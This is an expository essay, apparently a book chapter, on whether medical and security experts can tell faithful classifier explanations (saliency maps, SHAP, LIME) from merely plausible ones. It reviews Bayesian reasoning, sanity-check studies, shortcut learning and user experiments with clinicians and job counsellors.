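Experts don't start from even odds, because they know a good deal before they see any explanation. In Bayes' rule this knowledge belongs in the prior odds. Suppose one radiologist is 90% sure beforehand that a classifier uses valid reasons, because it has done well at ten hospitals with different markers. Another puts the chance at 20%, because the developers trained this classifier on images from two hospitals, one of which treated most of the pneumonia patients. After five matches with a combined likelihood ratio of 4.95, the first radiologist should be 98% sure and the second 55% sure, so they can disagree without either being biased.

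The psychologist Jonathan Koehler went further in 1993 and argued that it can be rational to judge evidence itself more favourably when it agrees with one's beliefs. In experiments that MacCoun describes, Koehler gave people weak or strong beliefs about two fictitious issues and then showed them studies of low or high quality. Participants rated studies higher when the studies agreed with their new beliefs, especially if those beliefs were strong. Experts on both sides of the debate over extrasensory perception also favoured studies that agreed with them, the sceptics more strongly than the parapsychologists.

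A rational person could also do this, even though it looks like confirmation bias. Pilgrim, Sanborn and colleagues (2024), in *Confirmation bias emerges from an approximation to Bayesian reasoning*, discuss someone who is 80% sure of a claim and consults a source of unknown quality. The source is equally likely to be reliable (right 75% of the time) or useless (right 50% of the time). By Bayes' rule, the chance that it is reliable rises from 50% to 57% if it agrees with the claim and falls to 41% if it disagrees. A source that contradicts well-founded knowledge is therefore more likely to be unreliable. So a pathologist who sees a heat map highlight irrelevant tissue has grounds to trust the classifier or the explainer less, and a match justifies some additional trust.

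Von Sydow, Merdes and Hahn (2019), in *The Temporal Dynamics of Belief-based Updating of Epistemic Trust*, distinguish between judging a source by outcomes and judging it by one's own beliefs. People can learn how good a pregnancy test is by comparing its results with who turns out to be pregnant. An expert who checks an explanation against domain knowledge can compare it only with beliefs. The paper describes simulations from Hahn, Merdes and von Sydow (2018), *How good is your evidence and how would you know?*, in which some simulated people adjusted their trust in a source according to how well it fitted their beliefs, while others kept their trust fixed. The two groups ended up with similar errors, and those who adjusted their trust did slightly worse when the source was good. Some prior knowledge, which experts have, turned this slight disadvantage into a small advantage, but the errors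 remained large under many conditions.

The rational defence also has limits. A radiologist's knowledge is mostly about disease, not about which features this classifier uses. Prior beliefs may set the starting odds, but wanting or expecting a match doesn't make it stronger evidence. According to MacCoun, a conclusion that leans on prior belief is defensible as long as the person estimates the strength of the evidence soundly and combines it coherently with that belief.

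Background beliefs can legitimately affect the likelihood ratio. Jern and colleagues imagine two people who glance at an unfinished chess game between Smith and Jones and agree that white is winning. One concludes that Smith is the better player and the other that Jones is, because they disagree about who is playing white. With explanations, the relevant belief is that the explainer is informative. A radiologist who has good grounds for that belief, beyond the heat map looking right, is right to give a match more weight than a colleague who doesn't.

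An expert who checks an explanation against prior knowledge can end up counting the match twice. In a 1979 experiment, Lord, Ross and Lepper showed student supporters and opponents of the death penalty two invented studies, one that found a deterrent effect and one that didn't. Students on each side thought better of the study that agreed with them, whichever research method it used. In a passage quoted by MacCoun and by Pilgrim and colleagues, Lord, Ross and Lepper accept that people judge new evidence in the light of their beliefs, but object that the students then used this already tilted evidence to strengthen the same beliefs. A radiologist makes the same mistake by deciding that a heat map must be faithful because it is plausible, then citing its faithfulness as proof that the classifier is sound.

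People may do this without wanting any particular answer. Pilgrim and colleagues point out that each new piece of evidence links a person's beliefs about a claim to their beliefs about its source. After five matches, for example, the radiologist can nearly rule out a shortcut classifier if the explainer is informative, but not if it is uninformative. Keeping track of all such links would take an impossible amount of memory, so they propose that people store the beliefs separately and forget how they are connected. If the radiologist updated in that way, five matches would lead to 97% confidence instead of 83%, and further matches would push it past the ceiling towards certainty.

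### When does a match warrant trust?

A run of matches justifies substantial trust under four conditions:

- Evidence other than the matches shows that the explainer describes this classifier faithfully on this kind of input, so that q is small.
- A classifier that used a likely shortcut would probably have produced a mismatch in the cases examined, so that b is small.
- The cases are a random sample of those for which the expert means to rely on the classifier, with the hard ones included.
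- The expert is right about which features are valid, and didn't learn it from the classifier.

Under these conditions, the expert's trust can meet Jacovi, Miller and colleagues' test for warranted trust. If developers replaced the classifier with one that relied on a shortcut, mismatches would appear and the expert's trust would fall.

Such matches support only a narrow contract, that the classifier relies on valid features in cases like those in the sample. The contract doesn't cover patients unlike those in the sample or guarantee that any single diagnosis is correct. Ferrario and Loi (2022) relate the justification of a medical AI system's trustworthiness to the need to monitor it during use. In those terms, good matches could entitle a hospital to spend less time searching for markers and other shortcuts in X-rays of the kind it sampled. The hospital would still have to compare the classifier's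 diagnoses with what its patients turned out to have.

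## How can an explanation match expert knowledge and still misdescribe the model?

The calculations above assumed a hypothetical 20% chance that the explainer would produce a match whatever the classifier did. This failure does occur in practice. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested for it in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* by destroying what a classifier had learned and checking whether its heat maps changed.

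### Heat maps that barely depend on the classifier

Adebayo and colleagues tested saliency methods, which compute heat maps from a neural network's internals. The simplest method uses the gradient, which measures how much a category's score would change if each pixel changed slightly. Guided Backprop is similar but discards negative values on the way back through the network, which makes the map look cleaner. Grad-CAM uses the network's last convolutional layer and gives a coarser map. Guided Grad-CAM multiplies a Grad-CAM map by a Guided Backprop map.

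Their main test has four steps.

1. Compute a heat map for an image with the trained network.
2. Replace the learned weights in the layer nearest the output with random numbers, and compute the map again.
3. Do the same to the next layer down, and continue until every weight in the network is random. For one widely used image classifier, Inception v3, this took 17 stages.
4. Compare each new map with the original, using the rank order of the pixels' scores and measures of visual similarity.

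A network with random weights has learned nothing, so a map that describes what a trained network learned should change when the trained weights are replaced with random ones. Gradient and Grad-CAM maps did change, but Guided Backprop and Guided Grad-CAM maps stayed almost the same. For a network that estimated a child's age from a skeletal X-ray, the Guided Backprop map was virtually indistinguishable from the map for a network with completely random weights. A radiologist who approved of the first map because it highlighted the bones would have had the same reason to approve of the second.

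In another test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the training labels and trained a network until it had memorized more than 95% of them. The network did no better than chance on new images. For handwritten digits, Guided Backprop still highlighted most of the digit. With integrated gradients, which adds up gradients as the image fades in from a blank, the signs of the scores changed, but the shape of the digit remained visible. Adebayo and colleagues thought an analyst could mistake such an explanation for a legitimate one.

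"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" compared saliency maps to the output of an edge detector, an image-processing tool that marks sharp transitions and uses no classifier. The maps from Guided Backprop looked very similar to that output. Edges outline objects, and a photograph's label usually refers to its main object, so a map of the edges will often seem to highlight the right thing.

In a later paper, *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Yona and Greenfeld (2021) dispute how much the randomization test proves, arguing that its result depends on the images. A picture of a digit contains only the digit, so a correct map could highlight it for both a trained network and a random one. They therefore built images from two photographs, such as an espresso next to a baboon, with only one photograph determining the label. Guided Backprop highlighted only the espresso for the trained network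 but highlighted both objects for a random one.

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, found two problems with how the randomization test scores explanations. Random noise does very well because two unrelated patterns of noise have little in common. Randomizing the upper layers also leaves the lower ones intact, and a pixel that has no effect on the lower layers can't affect the output, so a faithful map should keep some of its structure. When Binder and colleagues instead blurred parts of the image and measured the effect on the output, Guided Backprop was clearly more faithful than plain gradients.

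So a method may still be useful if it fails the randomization test, or little better than noise if it passes. The 2022 review *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* calls sensitivity to the model's parameters necessary but not sufficient for a correct explanation.

These criticisms defend Guided Backprop as a method, but they don't help the radiologist with the skeletal X-ray. If the map looks the same for a trained network and a random one, the radiologist can't tell from it which network produced it, whatever the method can do on other images. The problem is probably worst when the feature the expert hopes to see is also the most conspicuous one in the image. *Feature salience* (2026) argues that visual prominence drives explanations more than usefulness for the task does. Brain lesions often stand out in MRI scans, as do cancerous cells in tissue images, so a method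 that follows prominence can appear right just because it highlights what stands out.

Newer methods can fail in similar ways. In 2026, *Classification of Foot-and-Mouth and Lumpy Skin Disease in Cattle* applied the randomization test to heat maps for several pretrained image networks. Randomizing only the last block changed the predicted category for a third to two thirds of the images, but the maps from one method, LeGrad, barely changed, with correlations above 0.93 between the original and new maps. LeGrad's maps did change when the whole network was randomized, and maps from a method that combines gradients with the network's activations passed the test.

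### The right place, for an unknown reason

As in the fatty liver example, even an accurate heat map shows only where the classifier found evidence, not what the evidence was. Chanda, Hauser and colleagues (2024), in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, call this the interpretability gap. Suppose a classifier diagnoses melanoma and the map highlights the lower left of the lesion. The dermatologist looks there, finds a recognized sign of melanoma, and assumes that the classifier used it. But the region might also contain a ruler or a surgical skin marking, which can correlate with the diagnosis in the training data, presumably because doctors measure and mark the lesions that worry them. The map would look the same whether the classifier relied on the sign or the ruler.

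Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, uses a photograph of a husky to show how an explanation can look right and still misdescribe the model. The map of the evidence for "Siberian husky" looks essentially the same as the map of the evidence for "transverse flute". Anyone who saw only the husky map would probably think it explained how the network recognized a dog. Rudin therefore objects to the common practice of showing maps only for the correct label. Under that practice, a classifier could be wrong every time and still have maps that look sensible.

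In *Exploring the clinical value of concept-based AI explanations in gastrointestinal disease detection*, one doctor found heat maps useful for checking whether clinicians and the model focused on the same area. Another participant pointed out that models don't necessarily interpret images as doctors do.

Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021), in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence*, warn that failed explanations can cause problems in decisions about individual patients. They advise against requiring explainability for clinical models and recommend rigorous validation instead, both on the developers' own data and elsewhere. Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025), in *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*, summarize the objection that explanations can be useful for studying a model in general, but a doctor often can't tell whether the explanation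 for one patient is sensible and has to rely on unwarranted intuition.

They reply that this mostly applies to images. In a patient record, each feature has a clear meaning. If an explanation lists body mass index and blood glucose, the doctor at least knows which quantities it refers to and may be able to judge whether the output is sensible.

That removes the guess about whether the classifier used the ruler or the lesion, but it doesn't make the explanation faithful. Rudin gives an example from criminal justice, where every feature has an obvious meaning. Suppose a model predicts rearrest from age and criminal history but not race. Because race correlates with both features in the data, a second model that uses race could reproduce the predictions fairly well. Its explanation would be that someone is likely to be arrested because they are black, which is not how the original model works.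 Rudin thinks the news organization ProPublica may have made this mistake when it fitted a linear model to COMPAS, a proprietary tool used in parole and bail decisions.

The decision tree that Alzubi and Stahl fitted to their attack detector could also have reached some of the same answers by using different features from the detector.

### Six explanations of the same decision

An expert usually sees one explanation, which someone else chose from many possible ones. In *Evaluating Explanation Methods for Deep Learning in Security*, Warnecke, Arp and colleagues (2019) compared six explanation methods, including LIME, SHAP, LEMNA and integrated gradients. They applied the methods to two Android malware detectors, a detector of malicious PDF files, and VulDeePecker, which looks for vulnerabilities in source code. For most of these systems, they compared the ten features each method ranked highest.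 The lists differed considerably, and for VulDeePecker every method had a different top ten.

In one example, a program reserves space for 50 characters and then copies 100 characters into it, which overwrites the memory beyond that space. VulDeePecker correctly flagged the code. Integrated gradients highlighted wmemset, a command that fills a separate block of memory with characters before the copy. LIME highlighted memmove, the command that does the copying, and counted wmemset as evidence against a vulnerability.

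A security analyst would probably prefer LIME's explanation, because the overflow happens at memmove. The analyst would suspect that line because 100 is more than 50, but the classifier can't compare the two numbers, because VulDeePecker replaces numbers with placeholders such as "INT0" before the code reaches the network. Even if LIME correctly identifies memmove as important, the classifier must have relied on something other than the mismatch in size.

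Warnecke and colleagues suggest choosing between explanations by measuring descriptive accuracy, which works like Guo and colleagues' removal test. An explanation is better if the classifier's score for its original answer falls faster as the top-ranked features are removed. LIME and integrated gradients were nearly tied as the best methods for VulDeePecker, with average scores of 0.571 and 0.574 (lower is better), compared with 0.869 for SHAP. Two methods can therefore be about equally faithful on average and still contradict each other about a particular piece of code. The analyst would need to run the test on that code to choose between them.

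The variety of methods also makes a match easier to find. Suppose a classifier relies on a shortcut, and each of six methods has an independent 30% chance of producing an explanation that still matches expert knowledge. The chance that at least one matches is 1 − 0.7⁶, or 88%. If a valid classifier always yields a match, a match from a method chosen in advance has a likelihood ratio of 1/0.3, or 3.3, in favor of validity. A match from the best-looking of the six has a ratio of only 1/0.88, or 1.1, which is almost no evidence.

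Real methods are not fully independent, so the effect would be smaller in practice. It can also occur without dishonesty. A developer might try several methods, find that most give confusing results, and honestly conclude that the one with sensible results is the one that works. Attackers can also deliberately manipulate explanations so that they look acceptable but no longer reflect the reasons for the output.

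### Shortcuts that an expert doesn't suspect

A faithful explanation exposes a shortcut only if the expert recognizes it as one. Warnecke and colleagues found that features unrelated to security contributed strongly to the predictions in all four of their tasks. Such features don't always look out of place. The gradient explanation for one harmless Android app listed the touchscreen, the category that lets an app appear in the phone's launcher, and permission to use the internet. An analyst could read that list as a fair description of an ordinary app or as an artifact of the training data.

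*Artificial intelligence in digital pathology*, a review, suggests that a heat map highlighting tissue folds, background or scanner artifacts may reveal that the model has learned a spurious correlation. This works when the misleading feature and the tumour are in different parts of the image. If one hospital's scanner produces slightly sharper images, the difference affects every pixel, including those that show the tumour. A classifier that relied on sharpness could still produce a heat map centred on the tumour, and the pathologist would have no reason to object.

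Something similar could happen with chest X-rays. The beam usually passes through the patient from back to front, but hospitals often send it from front to back when a patient is too ill to stand. In the test data for *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (2026), front-to-back images made up 84% of those from Stanford, 38% of those from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and none of those from two Vietnamese hospitals.

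A classifier trained on chest X-rays taken with the beam in different directions could learn that the direction predicts illness. The direction also changes how large the heart appears, so the classifier might detect the direction from the heart's outline. A radiologist who saw the heart highlighted would probably assume that the classifier was detecting an enlarged heart.

A heat map can be produced even when a model's answer doesn't depend on the image. *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (2026) concerns models that take both images and text. If such a model can answer from the text alone, a saliency method can still produce a map that highlights some part of the X-ray.

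### How faithful are current methods?

Recent results are better for ordinary image classifiers than for vision-language models. *Attention Without Grounding* (2026) applied three tests to medical heat maps:

- whether a map overlaps the marked abnormality more than it overlaps shifted or randomly placed boxes;
- how well it agrees with outlines that radiologists drew;
- whether covering the highlighted patches affects the output, which took 256 runs of the model for each case.

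Every vision-language model failed at least one of these tests. The classifiers trained on chest X-rays passed all three, so a heat map can be informative about a classifier.

*Rethinking Visual Attribution for Chest X-ray Reasoning in Large Vision Language Models* (2026) found that none of 11 existing methods was consistently faithful for vision-language models. Grad-CAM and integrated gradients, which are common for image classifiers, did poorly. The paper scored each method by how well its map overlapped the relevant region. Overlap is a good measure of faithfulness only if the model used that region, because if it used something else, a faithful map should miss the region.

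A classifier's maps can pass the tests and still often miss the disease. *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* recorded how often the peak of a Grad-CAM map fell inside the radiologists' outline. Across 520 findings, the peak fell inside 57.5% of the time with DenseNet-121, a convolutional network, and 38.1% of the time with ViT-B/16, a transformer. Radiologists who marked the most representative point hit the outline 88.8% of the time. When a map missed, the hit rate alone couldn't show whether the classifier had used something else or Grad-CAM had put the peak in the wrong place.

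The results also depended heavily on the condition. For enlarged hearts in the NIH images, DenseNet-121's maps hit the outline 96.4% of the time. But the heart is large and near the middle of the image, so a method that always highlighted the middle of the chest would probably do well too. A match on an enlarged heart is therefore weaker evidence than a match on a small abnormality near the edge of a lung.

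Developers can improve the hit rate by training a classifier so that its explanations fall in the right places, a technique called explanation regularization. The title of one 2026 paper warns against misreading this improvement: *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains*. An expert then learns less from a well-placed map, because the classifier may have learned to produce such maps without relying more on the disease.

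Tests of faithfulness can disagree. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026) compared seven heat-map methods for a classifier of breast MRI scans and found that their ranking may depend on how researchers alter the image during the test. Binder and colleagues found a similar disagreement between randomizing the network and blurring the image. A claim that a method is "faithful" therefore needs to specify the test.

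### Do interpretable models solve the problem?

Rudin's solution is to replace separate explanations with inherently interpretable models, whose workings people can follow directly. For example, a model can be a short list of if-then rules, which can't misdescribe the model because they are the model. Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) argue in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* that a separate explanation of an opaque model is either unfaithful or of unknown faithfulness, because if people knew it to be completely faithful, the model would no longer be opaque.

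Rudin argues that if a tenth of the explanations are wrong, people can trust neither the explanations nor the model, which seems too strong. Explanations that are wrong 10% of the time are still evidence, and an expert who knows the error rate can allow for it. People can also come to trust a model because of its results. The more serious problem is that experts seldom know the error rate and can't tell which explanations are wrong.

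Rudin disputes the usual objection that interpretable models are less accurate, arguing that the difference is often small when the data consist of meaningful features, as patient records do. The accuracy of different algorithms differed by at most 1% in a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid. Three rules based on age and past crimes predicted rearrest about as well as COMPAS, which needs more than 130 factors. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) adds that many different models may fit a dataset about equally well, which gives developers a chance to find one that people can understand.

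Images are harder to explain, because a rule about individual pixels would mean nothing to a doctor. Concept-based models are meant to solve this by using features that doctors have names for. Such a model might report a particular sign of melanoma in the lower left of a lesion. A heat map would only highlight the area, leaving the dermatologist to guess which feature the highlight refers to.

These models are still uncommon. Chanda and colleagues cite a review of 29 studies of explanations for skin images, only two of which used inherently interpretable methods. They attribute this to the models needing training data labeled with concepts and often performing worse. Both studies analyzed the concepts across a whole dataset, which is useful for quality control but doesn't tell a doctor why the model gave its answer for one patient. Chanda and colleagues built a system that explains individual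 diagnoses in dermatologists' terms, and its explanations aligned strongly with dermatologists' own.

An explanation that matches expert knowledge is plausible, but the network may detect a concept in a way that the concept's name doesn't reveal. If most of the training images with a certain medical sign also contained a ruler, the network could learn to report the sign whenever it detected a ruler. A dermatologist would then see a familiar medical term even though the network had relied on the ruler. Experts can see from a concept's name what the network is supposed to detect, but someone still has to test whether it does.

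Building the explanation into the model doesn't guarantee faithfulness either. *SMILE* (2026) describes a medical classifier trained together with its own explainer. When everything except the regions marked as important was removed from a set of CT scans, the classifier's confidence in its original answer fell by 30.2% on average. For a similar model without the built-in explainer, the drop was 36.4% with regions chosen by LIME and 48.1% with regions chosen by SHAP. The built-in explanations did better on this test, but the classifier may still have relied on something outside the marked regions, or it may have reacted to the unnatural appearance of a scan with most of its contents missing.

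A fully readable model avoids these doubts about the explainer, but an expert can still misjudge its rules. For example, a rule might raise the estimated risk of pneumonia for every front-to-back chest X-ray. A radiologist might well approve, because these X-rays are often taken of patients who can't stand, and those patients are often sicker. At a hospital that takes nearly all its X-rays from front to back, the same rule would raise the estimated risk for almost everyone.

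## Do experts judge explanations by faithfulness or by familiarity?

Experts can't tell how faithful an explanation is by looking at it, but someone else could measure its faithfulness and show them the result. In *Is Ignorance Bliss?*, Han, Ektefaie and colleagues (2023) tested whether experts would use that information. They concluded that experts base their trust on plausibility and laypeople on faithfulness.

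### An experiment with invented explanations

Han and colleagues recruited 22 doctors from two Massachusetts hospitals and 22 computer science students. The participants imagined that they were helping a company or regulator decide whether to recommend various image classifiers. The classifiers performed three tasks:

- telling lobar pneumonia, which appears on an X-ray as a white area in one lobe of the lung, from pneumothorax (a collapsed lung), which appears as a darker area;
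- telling male from female monarch butterflies;
- telling monarchs from viceroys, a similar-looking species.

The researchers taught neither group about X-rays, so the doctors were the experts and the students were the laypeople. They reversed these roles for identifying the sex of butterflies by teaching only the students that males have black spots on their hindwings and have thinner veins. They taught both groups to tell monarchs from viceroys.

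In each task, participants classified four images themselves and saw an explanation of a classifier's output for each one. The explanation consisted of a heat map and an "F-score", a measure of faithfulness that Han and colleagues devised. The score is the proportion of altered versions of the input on which a simple model like LIME's gives the same or nearly the same output as the classifier, so a score close to 1 means the explanation is faithful.

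Han and colleagues invented the classifiers and drew the heat-map explanations in Adobe Illustrator. Each map highlighted either the relevant part of the image or an irrelevant part. They paired each map with a very high F-score (such as 0.95) or a very low one (such as 0.05). Participants saw all four combinations in each task and believed each came from a different classifier. They rated each classifier on a five-point scale from "reject the model" (−2) to "recommend the model" (2).

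The table shows how much each change to an explanation raised this trust score. Asterisks mark the effects that Han and colleagues counted as statistically significant.

| Change to the explanation | Doctors, X-rays (experts) | Students, butterfly sex (experts) | Students, X-rays (laypeople) | Doctors, butterfly sex (laypeople) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Implausible to plausible, high F-score | 1.81* | 1.50* | 0.23 | −0.10 |
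| Implausible to plausible, low F-score | 1.11* | 1.05* | 0.00 | 0.25 |
| Low to high F-score, plausible map | 0.82 | 0.50 | 0.32 | 0.45 |
| Low to high F-score, implausible map | 0.11 | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.80* |

For doctors looking at X-rays, plausibility mattered much more than faithfulness. Students who had just learned to tell male butterflies from female ones responded similarly. When both groups had learned to tell monarchs from viceroys, plausibility raised their trust by 0.95 to 1.63 points, while faithfulness changed it by between −0.11 and 0.30. So people seem to prefer plausible explanations once they know what to look for, even without years of training.

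The participants' comments fit these results. One doctor judged the classifiers by "whether the model looked at the relevant anatomy", while one student used the F-score for the X-rays because they couldn't tell whether the highlighted area was correct.

### Did the doctors ignore faithfulness?

The 0.82 effect in the table suggests that they didn't. Its p-value is 0.0026, meaning that an effect at least this large would occur about once in 400 such experiments if the F-score made no difference. This would be strong evidence from a single test, but Han and colleagues ran 36 tests, which made it more likely that at least one would produce a small p-value by chance, so they used a stricter threshold.

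They give this threshold as 0.05/36 = 0.0001, but 0.05/36 is about 0.0014. The asterisks in their results use the correct value. Under a threshold of 0.0001, the doctors' 1.11-point plausibility effect (p = 0.000245) would not have been significant either. The 0.82-point effect is not significant at either threshold, but that doesn't show it is zero. Its test statistic implies a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.3 to 1.3 points. The doctors probably gave some weight to faithfulness, at least when the heat map was plausible.

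When the heat map was implausible, the F-score made almost no difference to the experts' trust. A high score arguably should have lowered it. If a map highlights the wrong part of the chest, a high F-score confirms that the classifier relies on that part, whereas with a low score the classifier may be fine and the map wrong.

The 1.11-point effect is the clearer mistake. A map with an F-score of 0.05 reveals almost nothing about the classifier, so the area it highlights should hardly matter, but the doctors trusted the classifier considerably more when the map highlighted the right area.

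Han and colleagues write that laypeople "correctly focus on explanation faithfulness", which is doubtful for two reasons. A faithful explanation is a reason to trust a classifier only if the classifier's reasons are good, and laypeople can't judge that. The evidence that laypeople use faithfulness is also thin. Nothing significantly affected the students' trust in the X-ray classifiers, and the only significant faithfulness effect among laypeople came from the doctors who hadn't learned to sex butterflies. But that effect shows that doctors could use the F-score when they had little else to go on, so their weak response to it on X-rays wasn't simply a failure to understand an unfamiliar number.

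The paper has some other reporting problems. The doctors' test statistics for the two plausibility effects on X-rays, 5.78 and 4.5, are the same as those for one of the groups that compared monarchs with viceroys, although the average effects differ, so one pair may be a copying error. Han and colleagues also say they analyzed only experts who classified all four images correctly and laypeople who classified all four incorrectly, but the students' averages for X-rays work out only if all 22 students are included. Someone guessing between two answers would get all four wrong only one time in 16, so the actual rule for laypeople was probably different. These problems make the exact p-values less reliable, but they don't explain why three groups of experts all responded more to plausibility.

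The artificial setting is a bigger limitation. Han and colleagues told participants that every classifier was 97% accurate, which gave them a reason to trust all of them regardless of the explanations. In practice, a doctor often doesn't know how accurate a classifier will be on their own patients. The heat maps were also clearly right or clearly wrong, and the F-scores were extreme. Real explanations tend to match expert knowledge only partly, and they seldom come with a faithfulness score.

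### Smaller effects with working systems

The effect of plausibility looks much smaller in a study that used a working classifier. Chanda and colleagues had 116 clinicians, nearly all dermatologists or dermatology trainees, assess the same 15 images of skin lesions three times, at least two weeks apart. In the first round, the clinicians worked alone, diagnosing each lesion as melanoma or a nevus (a harmless mole) and choosing their reasons from a list of recognized signs. In the second round they saw the classifier's diagnosis, and in the third they also saw its explanation, which named signs from the same list and showed where they were. In both of these rounds, they rated their trust in the classifier's decision from 1 to 10.

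Chanda and colleagues used the Sørensen-Dice coefficient to measure how similar a clinician's reasons were to the system's. It is twice the number of shared signs divided by the combined length of the two lists, which is the same formula as Alquliti and colleagues' feature alignment F1. If a dermatologist chose two signs, the system named three, and one was on both lists, the overlap would be 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1.

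In the 871 cases where the clinician and the system made the same diagnosis, the correlation between overlap and trust was 0.087, where 0 would mean no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Overlap therefore accounted for less than 1% of the variation in the ranking of trust ratings.

Even a weak correlation could have arisen if the explanations had no effect. For instance, an obvious melanoma might lead the clinician and the system to choose the same signs, and the clinician might trust the diagnosis because the case was easy. To check for this, Chanda and colleagues correlated the same overlap scores with the trust ratings from the second round, when the clinicians had seen no explanations. The correlation was −0.05 and not significant. This suggests that clinicians were responding to the explanations in the third round, although the effect was tiny.

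There are several possible reasons why it was so small.

- **Overlap is not the same as plausibility.** A dermatologist might fail to list a sign but find it perfectly reasonable when the system points it out. The clinicians had also recorded their reasons weeks or months before they saw the explanations.
- **Dermatologists often disagree about reasons.** The average overlap between two clinicians looking at the same lesion was 0.28, almost the same as the 0.27 between clinicians and the system. An explanation that differed from a clinician's own was no stranger than a colleague's.
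- **None of the explanations was absurd.** They all used dermatologists' own vocabulary, so there was nothing like Han and colleagues' heat maps over the wrong part of the chest.
- **One common explanation was unpopular.** The system often justified a diagnosis of nevus by calling the lesion a "melanoma simulator", a harmless mole that resembles melanoma. It had learned this from one dermatologist who used the label for most of the nevi in the training data. Many clinicians disagreed with it.

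The correlation was 0.23 for melanomas and −0.1 for nevi, and Chanda and colleagues suggest that the "melanoma simulator" label may explain the difference. The melanoma figure may be closer to what a better set of explanations would produce, but it corresponds to only about 5% of the variation. Chanda and colleagues report the no-explanation comparison only for both diagnoses combined, so easy cases may have inflated the melanoma correlation.

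The clinicians' trust depended far more on whether they agreed with the diagnosis than on whether they shared the system's reasons. Across the second and third rounds, their average trust was 7.55 when they agreed with the system and 4.8 when they didn't. They also paid little attention to how sure the system was. In the third round, its explanations distinguished "strong evidence" of a sign from weaker evidence, but average trust was 6.95 when the system was confident and 6.96 when it was uncertain.

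Explanations did raise trust overall. Chanda and colleagues report an average increase of 17.5% between the second and third rounds, but the average rating rose only from about 6.7 to 6.95, which is less than 4%. The 17.5% is probably an average of each image's percentage change, which gives increases more weight than decreases. For example, a change from 2 to 4 counts as a 100% rise, but the reverse counts as only a 50% fall. Everyone saw the explanations last, so some of the increase could also have come from getting used to the system.

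### Familiar reasons in a job centre

Wan, Belo and Zejnilović (2022), in *Explainability's Gain is Optimality's Loss?*, studied familiar explanations in the everyday work of counsellors at a public employment agency in Europe. The counsellors judged whether newly registered jobseekers were at low, medium or high risk of being out of work for a year or more. They first saw a classifier's assessment, then kept it or replaced it with their own, and rated their confidence in the result from 1 to 5. At three of the six job centres, they also saw the six features that mattered most according to SHAP.

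Wan and colleagues inferred the counsellors' beliefs about unemployment, rather than asking about them, by finding the seven features that best predicted the counsellors' final assessments, such as the jobseeker's age and whether they received a social integration subsidy. They counted how many of these familiar features were among the six SHAP features. They could make the same count at the centres where nobody saw the SHAP explanations, which provided a comparison.

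Their regression results imply the following average confidence ratings.

| | No familiar features among SHAP's six | Four or more familiar features |
|---|---|---|
| Counsellors saw the explanation | 3.63 | 3.77 |
| Counsellors didn't see it | 3.88 | 3.73 |

Confidence was 0.14 points higher when the features were familiar among counsellors who saw the explanations, but 0.14 points lower in the same kinds of cases among those who didn't. The gap between these changes, about 0.28 points, is the estimated effect of seeing a familiar explanation.

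The table also shows that this effect came mostly from unfamiliar explanations. When four or more features were familiar, counsellors who saw the explanation were only slightly more confident than those who didn't (3.77 versus 3.73). When none were familiar, those who saw it were 0.25 points less confident.

The estimate also depends heavily on the comparison group. The effect is 0.28 when cases with four or more familiar features are compared with cases that had none. It falls to 0.08 when the comparison group also includes cases with one familiar feature, and to 0.03, which is negligible on a five-point scale, when it includes cases with up to two.

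Wan and colleagues interpret their results as confirmation bias, but they measured confidence in the final assessment, not trust in the classifier. The two can differ when a counsellor overrides the classifier. In a separate analysis, they identified features that tended to make counsellors raise the classifier's risk estimate. Among counsellors who saw the explanation and raised the estimate, confidence was about 0.07 points higher when SHAP's six features included at least two of these than when they included none. At the centres without explanations, the same comparison showed confidence 0.20 points lower, so the estimated effect is about 0.27 points. A familiar explanation can therefore make people more confident in their own judgement even when they reject the classifier's.

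The results are also less certain than the paper's p-values suggest. The researchers assigned whole job centres, not individual counsellors, to see the explanations, but they tested significance by shuffling individual cases. There are only 20 ways to choose three centres out of six, so a test that shuffled the centres could not produce a p-value below 1/20, or 0.05. Wan and colleagues argue that differences between centres are an unlikely cause because the effect grew as the difference in overlap grew. That is reasonable, but the thousands of cases still came from only six centres, so they are not independent observations. The counsellors had also seen the classifier's assessment before making their own, so the "familiar" features may partly reflect its influence.

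### When people can rely on what they already believe

Experiments can also overstate how much people learn from explanations, because people may get the right answer from their existing beliefs. *On the Interaction of Belief Bias and Explanations* (González, Rogers and Søgaard, 2021) discusses belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument by how believable it is instead of by its logic. In the paper's example, all birds are animals and no animals can fly, so no birds can fly. The argument is valid, but people are more likely to call it invalid than the same argument about cats, because they know that birds can fly.

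González and colleagues tested how this bias might affect evaluations of explanations. They recruited crowdworkers, not experts, and used language models that answer questions by selecting words from a passage. In one experiment, participants had to predict a model's answer, whether or not it was correct. One model answered the questions well, while another always picked the first occurrence of the question's last word in the passage.

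Without explanations, participants predicted the silly model's answer only 16% of the time. They gave the correct answer to the question 48% of the time, even though they saw the model's real answer after each attempt and could have worked out the rule. When they also saw highlights on the words that mattered most to the model, they predicted the silly model's answer 69% of the time with plain gradients and 58% with integrated gradients. For the good model, integrated gradients did better, at 84% compared with 79% for plain gradients. A researcher who tested only the good model would have concluded that integrated gradients were the better method.

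In a second experiment, participants saw explanations from two models and had to choose the one that would perform better.

| Models | Correct choices with plain gradients | Correct choices with integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|
| Good and silly | 89% | 95% |
| Good and mediocre | 85% | 52% |

Both methods worked well when one model was silly. When both models were reasonably sensible, participants who saw integrated gradients did about as well as chance. In about half of their comments, they complained that the highlighted words were irrelevant. González and colleagues point out that integrated gradients might still have been the more faithful method, in which case an engineer might have made better use of it.

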